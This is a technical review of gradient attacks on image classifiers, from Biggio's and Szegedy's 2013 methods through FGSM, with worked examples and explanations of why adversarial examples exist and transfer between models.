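# Gradient attacks on image classifiers: from the first methods to the Carlini–Wagner attack and its successors

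## What a gradient attack does: losses, distances and two search problems

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "frog". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, the weights, come from training on labelled pictures. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. The change to the pixel values is the perturbation, written δ, so an attack turns an image x into x + δ. A gradient attack uses calculus to find δ. It computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the classifier's error, moves the pixels in the direction that increases the error, and usually repeats.

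Most of the experiments use one or more of three image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour images, 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. ImageNet, the largest, contains photographs in 1,000 classes.

### From pixels to a loss, and back to the pixels

A network takes an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of h × w pixels is a vector of hw brightness values, each between 0 and 1. A colour picture has 3hw values because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue part. An MNIST digit is therefore a point in 784-dimensional space, and a CIFAR-10 picture is a point in 3,072-dimensional space.

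The network turns this vector into one raw score per class. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, these scores are the logits, Z(x). The softmax function then converts them into probabilities that sum to 1:

pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ)

The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit, since softmax keeps the order.

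Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the network does on an image x whose true class is y. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to y, or L(x, y) = −log p_y. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

Training lowers this loss by adjusting the weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in their MIT lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*. The attacker therefore needs the gradient with respect to the pixels, which has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Backpropagation computes this gradient by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output backwards, continuing past the first layer of weights to the input. One backward pass yields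 all 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 picture. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the same kind of pass to map which pixels most affect a class score.

Random noise is a poor substitute for the gradient, which gives the search a direction. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

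### The loss surface around one image

We can picture the loss around an image as a landscape, where each point on the ground is a nearby image and the height is the loss for that image. An image that the classifier gets right with confidence sits low, adversarial examples lie higher, and the gradient points in the steepest uphill direction.

The real landscape has hundreds or thousands of horizontal dimensions, so a drawing can only show a slice. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) gives a typical recipe. Compute the gradient g₁ at the image, pick a second direction g₂ at right angles to it, and evaluate the loss on a grid of images x + ε₁ sign(g₁) + ε₂ sign(g₂), with both coefficients running from −8/255 to 8/255. (The term "loss landscape" also has another meaning. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries* (2019) plots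 the loss over changes to the weights, which is a different surface altogether.)

A gradient gives the slope of the loss at a single point, so its usefulness depends on how quickly the loss surface bends. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) reports strong curvature near the data points of ordinary networks and much less after adversarial training, that is, training on adversarial examples. As a result, a simple attack did about as well as an elaborate one on the adversarially trained networks, although these are harder to fool overall. On ordinary networks, many small steps beat a single step by a wide margin. In networks that had suffered a training failure known as catastrophic overfitting, *SORA* (2026) shows a bump in the loss close to the original image that flattens out further along the signed gradient, so the slope at the original image is a poor guide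 to the loss a short distance away.

### What the attacker knows, wants and may change

To compute the gradient directly, an attacker needs white-box access, meaning knowledge of the network's architecture and weights. Carlini and colleagues justify assuming this access by Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. A classifier that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands attackers who know less, but the reverse does not follow.

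The attacker's aim can also vary. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs one chosen class t. The difference is large on ImageNet, because an untargeted attack may only make the classifier confuse a Siberian husky with an Alaskan malamute, an example from *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019).

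To judge whether a change δ is slight, researchers mostly use four measures of its size. The L∞ size is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 size is the Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares. The L1 size is the sum of the absolute changes. The L0 size is the number of places that changed, but what counts as a place varies. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once if any of its three values differs, while in some other attacks, each changed colour value counts separately.

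These measures can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. Shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, a common L∞ limit, gives an L∞ size of 0.031, an L2 size of about 1.74 and an L1 size of about 96. Turning one black pixel white in a greyscale image gives a size of 1 by all four measures, so this change is about thirty times larger by L∞ but smaller by L2.

None of the four distances matches human perception well, and Carlini and Wagner decline to name a best one. Carlini and colleagues call limits on these distances a poor match for real-world threats. They still defend using them because a classifier that fails even under these limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. This seems a reasonable argument for testing attacks this way, but a weak one for declaring any classifier safe.

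Whichever measure the attacker uses, every value of x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1, because otherwise the result is not an image.

### The two search problems

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) starts from two conflicting goals, worsening the classifier's loss and keeping the perturbation small. Fixing one and optimising the other gives two families of attack.

A fixed-budget attack takes a limit ε, the perturbation budget, and looks for the worst loss within it:

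maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here n is the number of pixel values and ‖δ‖ₚ the size of δ in the chosen measure. A minimum-norm attack has no budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The targeted versions instead minimise L(x + δ, t) in the first problem and require label(x + δ) = t in the second.

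With perfect solvers, the two problems would give much the same information. Let d*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label of a correctly classified image x. The image survives every attack with budget ε exactly when d*(x) > ε. Robust accuracy at ε, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack, is therefore the share that are correctly classified and have d*(x) > ε. Computing it for many values of ε gives a robustness curve. Conversely, someone with a perfect fixed-budget solver could approximate d*(x) by trying larger and smaller budgets.

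No such solvers exist for networks of useful size, and in practice the two problems are hard for different reasons. The fixed-budget problem has a simple constraint, but its objective is non-convex and can have many separate peaks. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) notes that people therefore approximate the answer with gradient methods. The minimum-norm problem has a simple objective but a difficult constraint. The label stays constant over whole regions and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and an attacker must replace it with a smooth loss.

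### A classifier with three pixels

A very small case makes all of this computable by hand. Let the example classifier take images of three pixels, with the margin

m(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 0.9

and let it return class A if the margin is positive and class B otherwise. (In terms of logits, Z_A = m and Z_B = 0.) The plain grey image (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has margin 1 − 0.5 + 1 − 0.9 = 0.6, so its label is A. Softmax gives A a probability of 0.646, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.437. The gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels is (−0.709, 0.354, −0.709). To raise the loss, then, darken the outer pixels and brighten the middle one.

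A perturbation changes the margin by 2δ₁ − δ₂ + 2δ₃. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the best attack moves each pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the margin, which reduces it by (2 + 1 + 2)ε = 5ε. The boundary therefore lies at L∞ distance 0.6/5 = 0.12. Under L2, the shortest perturbation is along the weight vector (2, −1, 2), whose length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so the distance is 0.6/3 = 0.2. Under L1, an optimal attack changes only one pixel with the largest weight, and changing one outer pixel by 0.3 is enough. The same change solves the L0 problem.

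| Measure | A smallest perturbation that gives B | Size |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (−0.12, +0.12, −0.12) | 0.6/5 = 0.12 |
| L2 | (−0.133, +0.067, −0.133) | 0.6/3 = 0.2 |
| L1 | (−0.3, 0, 0) | 0.6/2 = 0.3 |
| L0 | (−0.3, 0, 0) | 1 pixel |

For a linear classifier, the Lp distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the Lq norm of the weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015, *DeepFool*). The L∞ distance therefore depends on the sum of the absolute weights, and the L1 distance depends on the largest absolute weight.

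The rule ignores the pixel range, which can matter. Changing the middle pixel alone cannot reach class B, because the pixel would have to rise from 0.5 to 1.1. With the pixel at its maximum of 1, the margin is still 0.1.

In the fixed-budget problem on the same image, the worst loss within an L∞ budget of 0.1 is 0.644, at (0.4, 0.6, 0.4), and the label is still A. With a budget of 0.15, the worst loss is 0.771 and the label is B. The label switches where the loss reaches log 2, about 0.693.

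That threshold exists only because there are two classes. With ten classes, a loss of 0.8 means that the true class has probability 0.45. The label is correct if the other nine classes share the rest evenly, and wrong if one of them takes all of it. So a higher loss makes an error more likely without guaranteeing one, as Wiyatno and colleagues point out. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compares two networks adversarially trained at different budgets. Under a 20-step attack, their mean losses ended only 0.052 apart, but their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 differed by nearly 60 percentage points, and the weaker network's was 8.35%. The losses presumably come from a milder attack than the accuracies do, because a network that mislabels 92% of its images must have a mean loss of at least 0.63, and the reported losses were around 0.4. The safer reading is that mean loss under a mild attack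 is a poor predictor of how many labels will flip under a strong one.

### Why success proves something and failure does not

Suppose an attacker darkens the first pixel of the grey image by 0.3 and the label changes. The L∞ distance to the boundary is then at most 0.3, which is a valid bound even though the true distance is 0.12. Suppose another attacker brightens only the middle pixel, by 0.25, and gives up when the label stays A. This failure does not rule out a successful attack within a budget of 0.25, since a different perturbation less than half that size changes the label.

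For any classifier, every successful adversarial example gives an upper bound on the minimum distance, but a failed search gives no lower bound. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) uses such upper bounds for networks too large to solve exactly. Because a search can miss adversarial examples, an attack can only overestimate robust accuracy. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high figure may reflect a strong defence or merely a weak attack.

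A lower bound requires a proof that every image within the budget keeps its label. Computing the exact answer is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as networks grow. Verification programs therefore either produce approximate bounds or use much more computation, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

On a tiny network, the true minimum distance can be computed to show how loose the upper bounds are. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, trained an MNIST classifier with 24 hidden neurons per layer. They ran Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack on ten digits with nine target labels each. They then used a solver called Reluplex to search for closer adversarial examples, narrowing the distance step by step until it either found one or proved that none existed. Under L∞, the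 true minimum was on average 11.6% below the distance the attack had found. Only 38 of the 90 solver runs finished, and they were the ones with smaller distances, so that average may understate the gap. But on an adversarially trained version of the network, 81 of 90 finished, and the average gap was again 11.6%.

In many cases the attack did much worse than average. The true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's best result because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum, a point better than its immediate neighbours but not the best overall. A small initial step towards the true minimum was enough for gradient descent to find it, but random initial steps did not help much.

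## The first attacks by optimisation: Biggio and Szegedy, 2013

Two 2013 papers brought gradient attacks to neural networks, each addressing one of the two search problems. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, searched for perturbations within a fixed budget. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest perturbation that changes the label and introduced the term "adversarial examples".

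The two groups had different aims. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history by Biggio and Roli, who also co-wrote the evasion paper, traces attacks on linear spam filters back to 2004. Nonlinear classifiers looked safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files had worked for only 0.025% of the files. Biggio's group suspected that the attack was too weak and, with Šrndić and Laskov as co-authors, used the gradient to build a better one. Szegedy's group wanted to see what a network had learned, not to attack it, so they looked for the smallest change that would move an image into another class. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes were almost invisible.

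### Lowering the score within a maximum distance

Biggio and colleagues consider a classifier with two classes, legitimate and malicious, and a continuous score g(x), the discriminant function. A negative score means "legitimate". The attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰ and solves a fixed-budget problem with the score in place of the loss:

minimise g(x) over x, subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

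Here d is a distance chosen to suit the application. A score just below zero would evade detection, but the defender could undo the attack by shifting the threshold slightly. So the attacker uses the whole budget to make the score as low as possible.

A low score is not always trustworthy, however. Training constrains g only where there are training data, and descent can wander into empty regions where g is flat, or where the attacker's estimate of g is wrong. Biggio and colleagues therefore add a second term:

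F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate samples xᵢ that the attacker has collected. The kernel k is a bump that is highest at xᵢ and fades with distance at a rate set by h, so the sum estimates how densely legitimate data fill the area around x. A larger λ pulls the search towards inputs that resemble real legitimate ones, an effect the authors call mimicry. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

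1. Compute the gradient of F at the current point and rescale it to length 1.
2. Move a distance t against it.
3. If the new point is further than d_max from x⁰, project it back onto the edge of the allowed region.
4. Stop if F has fallen by less than a small constant ε.

The paper prints the stopping test as F(xᵐ) − F(xᵐ⁻¹) < ε, where m counts the steps. Any step that lowers F passes this test, so the loop would end at the first such step. The intended test must be F(xᵐ⁻¹) − F(xᵐ) < ε.

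Suppose class A in the example classifier is the malicious class and the margin is the score, with Euclidean distance, t = 0.05, d_max = 0.3 and λ = 0. The gradient is (2, −1, 2) everywhere, so each step lowers the margin by 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. Four steps lower the grey image's margin from 0.6 to 0, where the label changes. Two more lower it to −0.3, at the point (0.3, 0.6, 0.3). The seventh step exceeds d_max, so projection returns the image to the same point and the search stops. The final perturbation has length 0.3, which is 50% longer than the 0.2 needed to reach the label change.

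### Digits and PDF files

The digit experiment is more an illustration than a measurement, because Biggio and colleagues show only one image, a "3" altered to pass for a "7". The target was a linear support vector machine (SVM) trained on 100 images, a classifier that places a flat boundary as far as possible from the training examples on either side. The attacker could change the pixels by 5,000 grey levels in total, on a scale from 0 to 255, and took 500 steps of 10 levels each. Without the density term, the final image looked only faintly like a 7, but the SVM reliably classified it as one. With the density term weighted at λ = 10, the score fell more slowly and the image came to look like a blend of the two digits, which is worse for an attacker who wants people to keep seeing a 3.

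The malware experiment represented each PDF file by counts of about 100 structural keywords, features that no person looks at. Removing an object can corrupt a file but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only raise the counts, by up to 50 in total. Biggio and his colleagues gathered 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, trained the classifiers on half of them, and set each classifier to flag 0.5% of the harmless ones.

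Adding five to ten keywords got nearly every malicious file past a linear SVM. The gradient of a linear score is constant, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the heaviest weight, usually "/Linearized". SVMs with curved boundaries were somewhat harder to evade, and neural networks seemed much more robust, but the attack's failure on the networks was weak evidence of robustness. The network's score was g = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), where h is the raw output, and the gradient of g contains the factor g(1 − g), which is close to zero far from the boundary (about 0.001 at g = 0.999). For many files the descent could not start. The algorithm rescales every gradient to length 1, so I don't think the small gradient alone explains this.

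The stopping test probably ended the search, because F hardly changed from one step to the next. Descending on h would have removed the factor without changing the ranking of the files, since g rises whenever h does. The density term also gave the search a slope to follow, and with it the attack evaded the networks far more often.

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, deliberately produced a similar stall. They trained two SVMs with curved boundaries on a toy dataset, one with a kernel ten times narrower than the other. Both had 100% test accuracy. Descent from two starting points reached the boundary of the SVM with the wider kernel, but on the other it drifted away or needed many more steps. They present narrow kernels as a way to resist gradient descent, which is a fair description as long as it isn't taken to mean resistance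 to other attacks.

Biggio and colleagues also tested an attack by someone who cannot see the classifier's weights. This attacker collects 100 files, labels them with the target classifier, trains a substitute classifier on those labels and attacks the substitute. The evasion rate was only slightly lower than with full knowledge. Biggio and Roli call this the first experiment to show that adversarial examples can transfer from one model to another, though both models used the same learning algorithm.

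### The smallest perturbation, by L-BFGS

Szegedy and colleagues set themselves the targeted minimum-norm problem, with L2 as the measure, and replaced the condition on the label with a loss:

minimise c·|δ| + L(x + δ, t) over δ, subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The first term penalises distance and the second penalises a low probability for the target class. The constant c sets their relative weight.

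To solve this for a given c, they used box-constrained L-BFGS, a general method for finding a low point of a smooth function. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point, so it must take small steps. Newton's method also uses the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. It fits a bowl to the function and jumps towards the bottom. But a full table of curvatures needs an entry for every pair of pixel values, about 615,000 entries for an MNIST digit and 21 billion for an ImageNet photograph of 221 by 221 pixels. BFGS (the initials of Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno) estimates the curvature by comparing the gradients before and after each step. The L stands for "limited memory", because the method keeps only the latest few comparisons. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, kept 15 in their version of the attack. "Box-constrained"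 means that every pixel value stays between 0 and 1.

An outer search then varies c. Szegedy and colleagues describe it as finding the minimum c > 0 for which the result has the target label, but this wording is misleading. Because c multiplies the distance, a small c penalises distance only weakly, and the optimiser moves much further from the original image than it needs to. The smallest perturbation comes from the largest c for which the attack still succeeds.

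We can calculate this exactly for the example classifier, starting from the grey image with B as the target. The best perturbation runs along the weight vector, so a perturbation of length s leaves a margin of 0.6 − 3s, and the objective is c·s + log(1 + exp(0.6 − 3s)). Setting its derivative to zero gives a probability of c/3 for class A.

| c | L2 size of the best perturbation | Margin | Label |
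|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | A |
| 1.7 | 0.11 | 0.27 | A |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 0 | B |
| 1 | 0.43 | −0.69 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | −1.61 | B |

At c = 1.5 the attack finds the true minimum distance of 0.2. Every smaller positive c also succeeds, but with a longer perturbation, so there is no smallest successful c.

"Minimum" would be correct if the constant multiplied the loss, as it does in Tabacof and Valle's version. They double the constant until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly halve the interval between the last failure and the last success, starting each run from the previous perturbation. Carlini and Wagner still multiply the distance by c, but they square the distance and avoid the problem by looking for the c that gives the closest adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues note that the penalty method would be exact for a convex loss, but on a neural network it only approximates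 the smallest perturbation.

### How small the perturbations were

On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root mean square of the pixel changes. Multiplying this by 28, the square root of the 784 pixels in each image, gives the L2 norm. They attacked each model until its accuracy on the training images was zero.

| Model | Test error | Average distortion | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
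| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Linear, strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 200 | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Classifier on 400 autoencoder features | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

Weight decay penalises large weights during training, and an autoencoder is a network that learns features by reconstructing its input. The classifier that was hardest to fool was also the least accurate, so good test accuracy did not indicate robustness.

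Random noise did far less damage. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than the adversarial distortion for either network with two hidden layers, caused no errors on those networks. At 0.3, their error rates were 5% and 4.3%. At 1, where people can hardly read the digits, accuracy was still 51%.

For AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, or less than two grey levels out of 255 on the same scale as the MNIST figures. With an input of 224 by 224 colour pixels, this gives an L2 size of about 2.5, larger than for most of the MNIST models. The change is still hard to see because it is spread over nearly 200 times as many values as an MNIST image has.

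Szegedy and colleagues also mixed adversarial examples into the training data of a small MNIST network, and its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone. They saw an improvement only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, later wrote that it had been hard to experiment extensively with such training because L-BFGS required so much computation.

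### Transfer between models

Szegedy and colleagues then tested the examples made for each model on the others. Those made for the network with layers of 200 fooled the network with layers of 100 on 20.3% of images, while the rate in the other direction was 6.6%. Examples made for the linear classifier with strong weight decay fooled both networks nearly half the time, but these perturbations were more than twice as large. Some of the other error rates overstate the attack's effect. That linear classifier got 21.1% of the examples made for the network with layers of 100 wrong, but it already got 21.2% of the unaltered images wrong.

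A second experiment tested whether transfer depends on shared training data. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Examples made for the first network caused an error rate of 5.9% on the second, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When the perturbations were enlarged from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise of that size. Adversarial examples therefore carry over to a network that has seen none of the same images, but the smallest ones do so weakly. This fits the view of Biggio and Roli that minimal perturbations are useful for studying a model's sensitivity, but that maximum-confidence attacks are better for testing its security.

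### Pockets

The results led Szegedy and colleagues to ask how a network that labels new images well can fail on images that look the same. As a possible explanation, they suggested that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" that are too rare to turn up in a test set but "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so one lies close to virtually every test image.

The comparison with the rational numbers cannot be literally right, because a network's logits vary continuously with the pixels. There are rational numbers arbitrarily close to any number, but if the correct class is ahead at x, it is still ahead throughout some small ball around x, which therefore contains no adversarial examples. A real number drawn at random also has zero probability of being rational, whereas an adversarial example on which a wrong class is clearly ahead has a ball of others around it.

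Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, ask what would make a network create the many small pockets that the looser version scatters through the space. They propose a simpler picture, in which real images lie on a thin sheet within the space of all images. A boundary can separate the classes well on the sheet and still be tilted so that, just off the sheet, it passes close to the real images.

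If adversarial examples occur only in pockets, at very precise locations, it is also hard to see why separately trained networks should share them. Goodfellow and colleagues, Szegedy among them, argued that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches, and that the largely linear behaviour of networks explains both adversarial examples and their transfer. When they moved an image steadily along one such direction, the network misclassified it over long unbroken stretches. Tabacof and Valle added random noise to adversarial images, and found that the noise had to be considerably stronger than the original perturbation before all the images lost their adversarial label. The correctly classified originals were even more stable.

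Two papers measure more of the space. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 CIFAR-10 images and found the nearest boundary point to each, then the nearest in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, and the boundary usually stayed close between those directions too. They conclude that this contradicts the idea that adversarial examples are isolated. Fifty directions are few out of 3,072, but far too many for an isolated pocket of adversarial examples. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate that the inputs a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. This is weaker evidence about the shape of the region those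 inputs occupy, because the searches start from random noise, which is already spread over all the dimensions.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) shows that a flat decision boundary is enough to explain why random noise rarely causes errors even when an attack can easily find them. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ, a flat boundary lies at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the original image, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, that distance is 0.23. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical noisy image is 5.54 away from the original, over twenty times further, but it rarely crosses the boundary because nearly all of the noise runs parallel to it. This relation held approximately for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks.

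The same reasoning explains much of the 2013 comparison with noise. For the network with layers of 100 units, the average adversarial distance was 1.6. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would have to move an image 16 standard deviations towards a flat boundary at that distance to cross it, and it caused no errors. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 would still have to move the image more than five standard deviations, yet the error rate was 5%. This may be because some images are closer to the boundary than average, or because boundaries curve or lie closer than L-BFGS could find.

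## Stepping along the sign of the gradient: one step, then many

The L-BFGS attack computes a new gradient at every step and repeats the search for each value of c. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, computes one gradient and takes one step. In this fixed-budget attack, the attacker chooses an L∞ budget ε, perturbs the image by the full ε, and then checks whether the label has changed.

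### The best step under each limit

For a small perturbation δ, the loss is roughly a linear function of the pixels:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g · δ

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the original image. The attacker cannot change L(x, y), so the task is to make g · δ = g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ as large as possible while every δᵢ stays between −ε and ε. Each pixel value has its own term in the sum and its own limit, so the attacker can choose them one at a time. The best choice is +ε wherever the gradient is positive and −ε wherever it is negative:

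δ = ε sign(g)

Finally, the attacker clips any pixel value outside the range from 0 to 1. The result is still optimal for the linearised problem, because the range, like the limit on the perturbation, applies to each value separately.

A different limit gives a different step. Under L2, g · δ is largest when δ points the same way as g, so the best step is the gradient rescaled to length ε. Tanay and Griffin use this step for their linear classifiers. Under L1, a unit of budget spent on pixel value i raises the loss by |gᵢ|, so the attacker should spend everything on the value with the largest |gᵢ|. For the grey image of the example classifier, where g = (−0.709, 0.354, −0.709), the three steps are:

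| Limit | Best step | On the grey image | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | ε sign(g) | ε(−1, +1, −1) | 1.77ε |
| L2 | εg/‖g‖₂ | ε(−0.667, +0.333, −0.667) | 1.06ε |
| L1 | ε on one value with the largest gradient | ε(−1, 0, 0) | 0.71ε |

With ε = 0.10, FGSM moves the grey image to (0.4, 0.6, 0.4), the point with the lowest margin within that budget, but fails because the label is still A. With ε = 0.13, the margin is −0.05 and the label is B. The label changes at the true L∞ distance of 0.12 because FGSM solves the fixed-budget problem exactly for a linear classifier with two classes. Even for this classifier, the linear estimate of the loss is slightly too low (0.615 at ε = 0.10, when the true loss is 0.644), but the step direction is still right because the loss rises whenever the margin falls.

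FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a pixel value with a gradient of 0.0001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 0.7. This is sensible under L∞, because once one value has moved by ε, moving the others by ε doesn't increase the norm. But the perturbation is large by other measures, with an L2 norm of up to ε√n for an image with n pixel values.

### What one step achieved

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a softmax classifier with no hidden layers to 99.9%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1. This ε applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not comparable with the common limit of 8/255,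 which applies to pixel values between 0 and 1.

Goodfellow and colleagues defend the large budget of 0.25 by arguing that almost all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits. But the perturbation's L2 size can reach 0.25 × 28 = 7, about four times the average that L-BFGS needed on Szegedy's MNIST networks. FGSM finds an adversarial example quickly, but it is a poor method for finding one with a small perturbation.

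Its speed made adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on an equal mixture of two losses, recomputing the perturbation as the weights changed:

½ L(x, y) + ½ L(x + ε sign(g), y)

The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence on the examples it misclassified was 81.4%. Training with random noise in place of the gradient sign barely helped. The error rate was 86.2% when the noise added or subtracted ε at each pixel, and 90.4% when it was uniform between −ε and ε.

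### Many tiny changes, and the linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear unit to explain why a change too small to notice can have a large effect. The unit computes w · x, and adding the perturbation ε sign(w) to x raises this by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average magnitude of a weight. (The paper prints the perturbation as sign(w), but the factor ε is necessary for this result.) The effect grows in proportion to n, while the L∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels. If all the weights have magnitude m, adding or subtracting ε at random changes w · x by about εm√n, which for a CIFAR-10 image is 55 times less.

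They then argue that neural networks behave much the same way. Designers prefer nearly linear units because they are easier to train. A ReLU, for example, passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of one digit farther along the sign of the gradient by increasing ε, the logits of a maxout network followed nearly straight lines with a few bends.

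Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples transfer because all the networks resemble the linear classifier one would train on the same data. On adversarial examples that fooled both a maxout network and a softmax classifier, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. But the maxout network also agreed 54.3% of the time with a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored template. Guessing among nine wrong classes would give 11%. They conclude that the RBF network has a strong linear component, but it could equally be that some digits are easy for any kind of classifier to confuse.

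Tanay and Griffin point out that w · x grows with n as well, so the ratio between the perturbation's effect and the original activation need not change. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear SVM on each size. Both SVMs had a 2.7% error rate. To make the SVMs misclassify 99% of the digits, they needed an L2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The root mean square change per pixel was almost the same, 0.164 on the small images and 0.155 on the large ones, although the large images had about fifty times as many pixels.

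Enlarging a picture adds no information, however, and dimension can matter when the new pixels bring new evidence. Suppose that each of 3,072 pixel values is 0.01 above or below its average depending on the class, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. A linear classifier that adds up the evidence from every value is right 99.7% of the time. With only 100 values, it would be right 69% of the time. A perturbation of 0.02 per value, about 5/255, turns each class into the other, so the classifier that was right 99.7% of the time is now wrong 99.7% of the time. The extra dimensions allow a classifier to be accurate on a signal weaker than the perturbation, but they don't make the perturbation stronger relative to the signal.

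Linearity is also not enough to make a classifier vulnerable to small perturbations. Tanay and Griffin trained a linear SVM on images whose left half was noise and whose right half was either all black or all white. It separated the classes perfectly by looking only at the right half. Following the gradient from an image to the decision boundary turned that half grey, which people also see as halfway between the classes. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) uses a larger drop in accuracy under FGSM as an indication that a network is more linear. The SVM is a counterexample, because it is completely linear and FGSM with a small budget does not lower its accuracy.

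Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise from the data. They chose a random target class for each CIFAR-10 training image and perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it that class. They then relabelled the image with the target class, so the new training set looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content would learn the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%, more than four times chance.

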